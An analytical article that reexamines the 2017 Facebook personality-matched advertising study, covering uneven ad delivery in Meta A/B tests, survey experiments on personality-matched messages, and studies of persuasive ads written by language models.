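In *Advertising Got Micropersonal*, an article from Sharp's research institute, Sharp pointed out that the highest click rate in the beauty campaign came from introverts who saw an ad designed for extraverts. But the rate was only 0.36%, against 0.35% for the matching ad, and a retailer cares more about sales than clicks. The article also described the click rates as low by Facebook's standards. Low click rates don't show whether matching helped, though they could mean the ads were dull.

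Matz and colleagues answered that the interaction controls for the quality of the ads. They were right, since the introverted ads led to more purchases than the extraverted ones only among introverts.

Even with the interaction, mismatched ads may not be a fair comparison, because few retailers would deliberately show introverts an ad designed for extraverts. A more realistic alternative is to show everyone the same ads. In Study 1, the introverted ads brought in 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people across both audiences, while matching brought in 15.1. Matching therefore did about 11% better than showing everyone the introverted ads. This is much smaller than the 54% gain over mismatched ads, and it could be due to chance.

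In Study 2, with audiences of equal size, showing everyone the low-openness ad would have produced about 4% more installs than matching ads to personality. Only Study 3 compared tailored text with a company's ordinary ad, and the tailored text increased installs by 15%.

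## What later research found about ad delivery and matched messages

In 2018 the two sides agreed that Facebook's new testing tools should allow better experiments, and Matz and colleagues hoped for "unbiased A/B testing". Whether the tools can provide this depends on the type of test.

A lift test measures how much an ad adds to sales by withholding it from randomly chosen users. Delivery optimization treats these users the same as those who may see the ad, so the two groups stay comparable.

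A Facebook A/B test compares two ads or campaign settings and has no control group. Facebook randomly assigns each user to one ad and never shows that user the other. This would have fixed one flaw of the 2017 campaigns, in which the same person could see both types of ad. But being assigned to an ad only makes a user eligible to see it. Facebook still optimizes delivery separately for each ad, so the two ads can reach different kinds of people.

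### How uneven delivery is

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measured these differences in thousands of tests at Meta, Facebook's parent company. It compared groups of users on 86 characteristics. Fourteen were ordinary facts such as gender, age band, phone type and number of friends. The other 72 were numbers, hidden from advertisers, that Meta's software uses to summarize each user when it chooses ads.

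For each characteristic, the researchers calculated a standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For example, if users' ages have a standard deviation of ten years, a gap of two years gives a value of 0.2. The researchers treated 0.2 as the threshold for a meaningful difference.

| Tests | Number of tests | Differences significant at the 5% level | Differences above 0.2 |
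|---|---|---|---|
| Lift tests | 3,204 | 5% | 0.16% |
| All A/B tests | 181,890 | 25% | 22% |
| A/B tests with matching settings, aiming for purchases or similar actions | 8,173 | 32% | 14% |
| A/B tests with matching settings, aiming for awareness | 612 | 18% | 5% |
| The same, with one still image per ad and about one view per user | 3 | about 5% | 0% |

The share of statistically significant differences in the lift tests matches the 5% that chance alone would produce, but the share in the A/B tests is higher. The 22% figure probably includes some noise, because Burtch and colleagues worked from a tenth of the A/B tests' ad views and kept tests with as few as 30 sampled views per ad. In tests that small, chance would produce a difference above 0.2 more than 40% of the time. But this kind of noise would not make a quarter of the differences statistically significant.

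The 2017 campaigns aimed for purchases and installs. Tests with such goals had more uneven delivery than awareness tests, which are meant to reach as many people as possible. The figures support the critics' general worry, though they don't show how uneven delivery was in 2017.

By the same measure, the age differences in Study 1 were tiny. A gap of 0.7 percentage points in an age band that holds half the audience is a standardized difference of about 0.014. Hidden characteristics may have differed more, since 24% of the differences in Meta's internal numbers exceeded 0.2 across all the A/B tests, compared with 14% of the differences in ordinary facts.

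Even a small hidden difference could matter. In a hypothetical case where regular customers make up 1.7% of one ad's viewers and 1.0% of the other's, the gap would account for the whole Study 1 result, yet the standardized difference is only 0.06. Burtch and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.2 threshold comes from a very different kind of research and may not suit advertising.

### What the better tests can and cannot show

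An advertiser can make an A/B test much more balanced. Burtch and colleagues recommend keeping everything but the ad the same, including the audience, budget, bids and schedule, choosing by hand where the ads appear, and asking Facebook to maximize reach. Only three tests passed their strictest filter, but they found 17 older ones that met the same conditions, and these showed no clear imbalance either. A new test of five ads, which had more than 1.8 million views and limited each user to one view a week, also showed no clear imbalance.

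Where ads appear may matter more than it seems. Orazi and Johnston suggested a similar method in 2020, but Eckles, one of the 2018 critics, later pointed out that their tests had reached uneven audiences. Burtch and colleagues blame automatic placement, which let Meta decide whether an ad ran on Facebook or Instagram.

Advertisers can check only age and gender for themselves. Burtch and colleagues found that hidden characteristics tended to be unbalanced when any t-statistic (a difference divided by its standard error) for age or gender exceeded 1.5. The age difference in Study 1, with P < 10⁻¹⁸, corresponds to a t-statistic of almost 9.

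The hope for "unbiased A/B testing" therefore needs qualifying. Retailers can use an ordinary A/B test to find out which campaign will sell more on Facebook, including the effects of delivery. But psychologists who want to know which ad is more persuasive to the same people also need delivery to be balanced, and even the recommended settings do not guarantee that.

Running a separate lift test for each ad would not solve the problem, because the two ads could still reach different kinds of people. Suppose two equally persuasive ads each add 10 purchases per 100,000 keen shoppers and one per 100,000 other people. If keen shoppers are 20% of the first ad's viewers and 10% of the second's, the lift tests will correctly measure gains of 2.8 and 1.9 purchases per 100,000 viewers, and the first ad will look better only because of who saw it. Lift tests do exclude the purchases that people would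 have made anyway, which is an advantage over the 2017 design.

Meta has a commercial interest in advertisers trusting its tests. Three of the five researchers are regular employees who own Meta stock, and Burtch works there part-time. The fifth is Gordon, who co-wrote the 2018 letter.

### Matched messages in surveys

Researchers can avoid the delivery problem by choosing for themselves who sees each message, usually in an online survey. But these studies generally measure opinions or intentions instead of purchases.

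Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants. They recruited people from the top and bottom 30% for openness and showed each person the text of 15 real political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain. A language model had scored each ad's appeal to people high or low in openness. Ten of the ads matched the participant's level of openness and five did not, and half of the matching ads came with a pop-up warning about targeting. Participants rated each ad on a five-point scale.

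| Study | Matching ads | Matching ads with a warning | Mismatched ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.68 | 2.66 | 2.47 |
| 2a | 2.74 | 2.71 | 2.59 |
| 2b | 2.84 | 2.76 | 2.65 |

Matching raised the ratings by about 0.15 to 0.21 points, or 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. All three effects were statistically significant, though in Studies 2a and 2b the 95% intervals only just excluded zero. The warnings made almost no difference.

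These effects look small beside a 54% gain in purchases, but a small shift in opinion can cause a large percentage change in how many people do something rare. If people's inclination to buy followed a bell curve and only the most inclined 10 in 100,000 bought, raising everyone's inclination by 0.1 standard deviations would increase that number to almost 15. That is roughly the difference in Study 1 of the 2017 paper.

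The crude sorting in 2017 makes a gain as large as 54% less likely. If openness follows a bell curve, Carrella and colleagues' high and low groups were about 2.3 standard deviations apart on that trait. The audiences in the beauty campaign, which were sorted by Likes, differed by only 0.74 standard deviations in extraversion. If the effect of matching shrinks in proportion to the difference between groups, it would raise purchases by about 20%. This is a very rough estimate, because rating a political text is unlike buying cosmetics and the beauty ads also had pictures. It suggests that matching could plausibly have helped in 2017, but by less than 54%.

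Two earlier experiments on political ads gave mixed results. In *Inside the Voter's Mind*, Krotzek (2019) randomly assigned 199 Americans to one of five conditions. A message that fitted their personality made them feel warmer towards a candidate but did not significantly affect how likely they were to vote for that candidate. With only about 40 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

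Decker and Krämer (2023), in *Is Personality Key?*, randomly assigned 368 people to ads from an invented German party, written in an extraverted or introverted style. How people rated the extraverted style depended on their own extraversion, but matching ads to people's political views worked better than matching them to personality. When an ad contradicted their views, participants were more willing to vote for the party if the ad was in the introverted style.

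### Messages written by language models

Writing a separate ad for each personality used to take a lot of work. Language models made it easy, and in 2024 several groups tested whether the generated ads were persuasive.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky asked 440 people in Britain, and then 804, to rate real political ads. Ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of mismatch between a reader's openness and an ad's. They then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads for people high or low in openness, and randomly assigned about 800 participants per model to one version of each ad. The effect was only 0.03 points for ChatGPT's ads and 0.01 for GPT-3's, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

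Simchon and colleagues calculated that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. However, they counted people as persuaded if their rating of the ad crossed the middle of the scale, which does not show that they would change their vote.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported more encouraging results for ads and political appeals written by GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, 30 of the 33 effects they tested were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching to openness and extraversion worked fairly consistently, but matching to agreeableness did not.

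One of these studies closely resembled the beauty campaign, except that participants were randomly assigned to ads. Each of the 320 participants saw an iPhone ad aimed at either introverts or extraverts. They rated the ad higher when it matched their personality, with a standardized effect of 0.25 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.47). The effect on the price they said they would pay was only 0.04 (−0.19 to 0.27). The pattern was the same for political speeches, with an effect of 0.23 on ratings and a non-significant 0.08 on the amount people would donate.

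The last study compared personalized ads with generic ones, using ads ChatGPT wrote for 297 people whose personalities the researchers already knew. People who first saw a personalized ad for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a generic one, though the interval around that estimate nearly included zero. For Nike sneakers, personalized ads did not significantly affect ratings or the price people were willing to pay.

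In these studies, matching improved people's opinions of an ad more reliably than it increased what they would pay. In the beauty campaign, by contrast, matching increased purchases but not clicks. The survey results therefore support the 2017 finding less strongly than their positive ratings suggest, although this difference doesn't show that either result is wrong.

The largest experiment of 2024 found no benefit from tailoring messages, although it did not use personality. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) randomly assigned 8,587 Americans to a control group or to a message from GPT-4 on one of four political issues. The tailored messages drew on up to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party. They raised agreement by an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for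 a generic message and 3.1 for a message tailored to the wrong facts. Among the three types of message, the only statistically significant difference was between the generic and the wrongly tailored ones.

Comparisons between matched and mismatched ads also call for caution because a matched ad can look good simply when the mismatched one is unusually bad, even if a generic ad would have done just as well.

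Teeny and Matz objected that the null result was unsurprising because the experiment used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological characteristics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that such facts strongly shape political attitudes and that campaigns actually have access to them. They also agreed that other methods or stronger models might make personalization work. Both points are reasonable, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether personality matching works.

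Results remained mixed in later studies that used newer models. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with a version of GPT-5 that behaved like an introvert or an extravert. Matching the model's personality to the person's had little or no benefit, and introverts rated the introverted version as less trustworthy and less competent. People clearly preferred a model that shared their opinions.

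*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested ads for people high in openness or neuroticism with 400 participants. Participants chose the AI-written ads 51.1% of the time and the human-written ones 48.9%, a difference well within the range of chance. This suggests that AI can write personality-based ads about as well as people can, but it doesn't show that matching makes ads more persuasive. In a second study, with 800 participants, people chose AI-written ads that used general appeals, such as authority and scarcity, 59.1% of the time.

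Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured real behaviour, though with very little money at stake. In two experiments with 658 and 642 participants, people read appeals for cancer charities and then chose whether to keep a ten-cent bonus or donate some of it. The researchers tailored the appeals to age, gender, politics and religiosity, not personality. They reported that appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse in the first experiment and that personalized appeals did better in the second.

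*Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still described a divided literature, with tailored messages beating generic ones in some studies and tailoring adding little in other large studies.

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see personality-matched or mismatched ads in an ordinary setting and then recorded what they bought. An A/B test with balanced delivery could come close if researchers ran it separately among introverts and extraverts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% gain, the test would need about 950 purchases, which would take 7.6 million people at the beauty campaign's purchase rate. A campaign that aimed for reach would probably need even more people, because Facebook would not be directing the ads to likely buyers.

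### How the authors later used the 2017 result

In their 2019 article, Matz and Kosinski wrote that matching ads to people's personalities "significantly altered their behavior as measured by clicks and purchases". They did not mention the 2018 critique or the question of random assignment, and they suggested the original paper as further reading but not the letter or the reply.

They also repeated the original paper's headline gains of 40% and 50%, but described them as gains over mismatched ads "or counterparts that were not personalized". Both figures came from comparisons with mismatched ads. In the puzzle-game campaign, matched ads drew 30% more clicks and 15% more installs than the company's ordinary ad.

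The article concluded that Facebook's advertising platform had made it possible to influence thousands of people's behaviour based on their psychological traits. Even if the ads caused the whole difference, the 2017 figures imply fewer than a thousand extra clicks, purchases and installs across the three campaigns.

Matz cited the 2017 paper again in the 2024 article with Teeny and colleagues, as evidence that matched messages work better than non-personalized ones. The article's 86 references do not include the critique. Matz and her coauthors acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether matching makes a message more persuasive or mismatching makes it less so.
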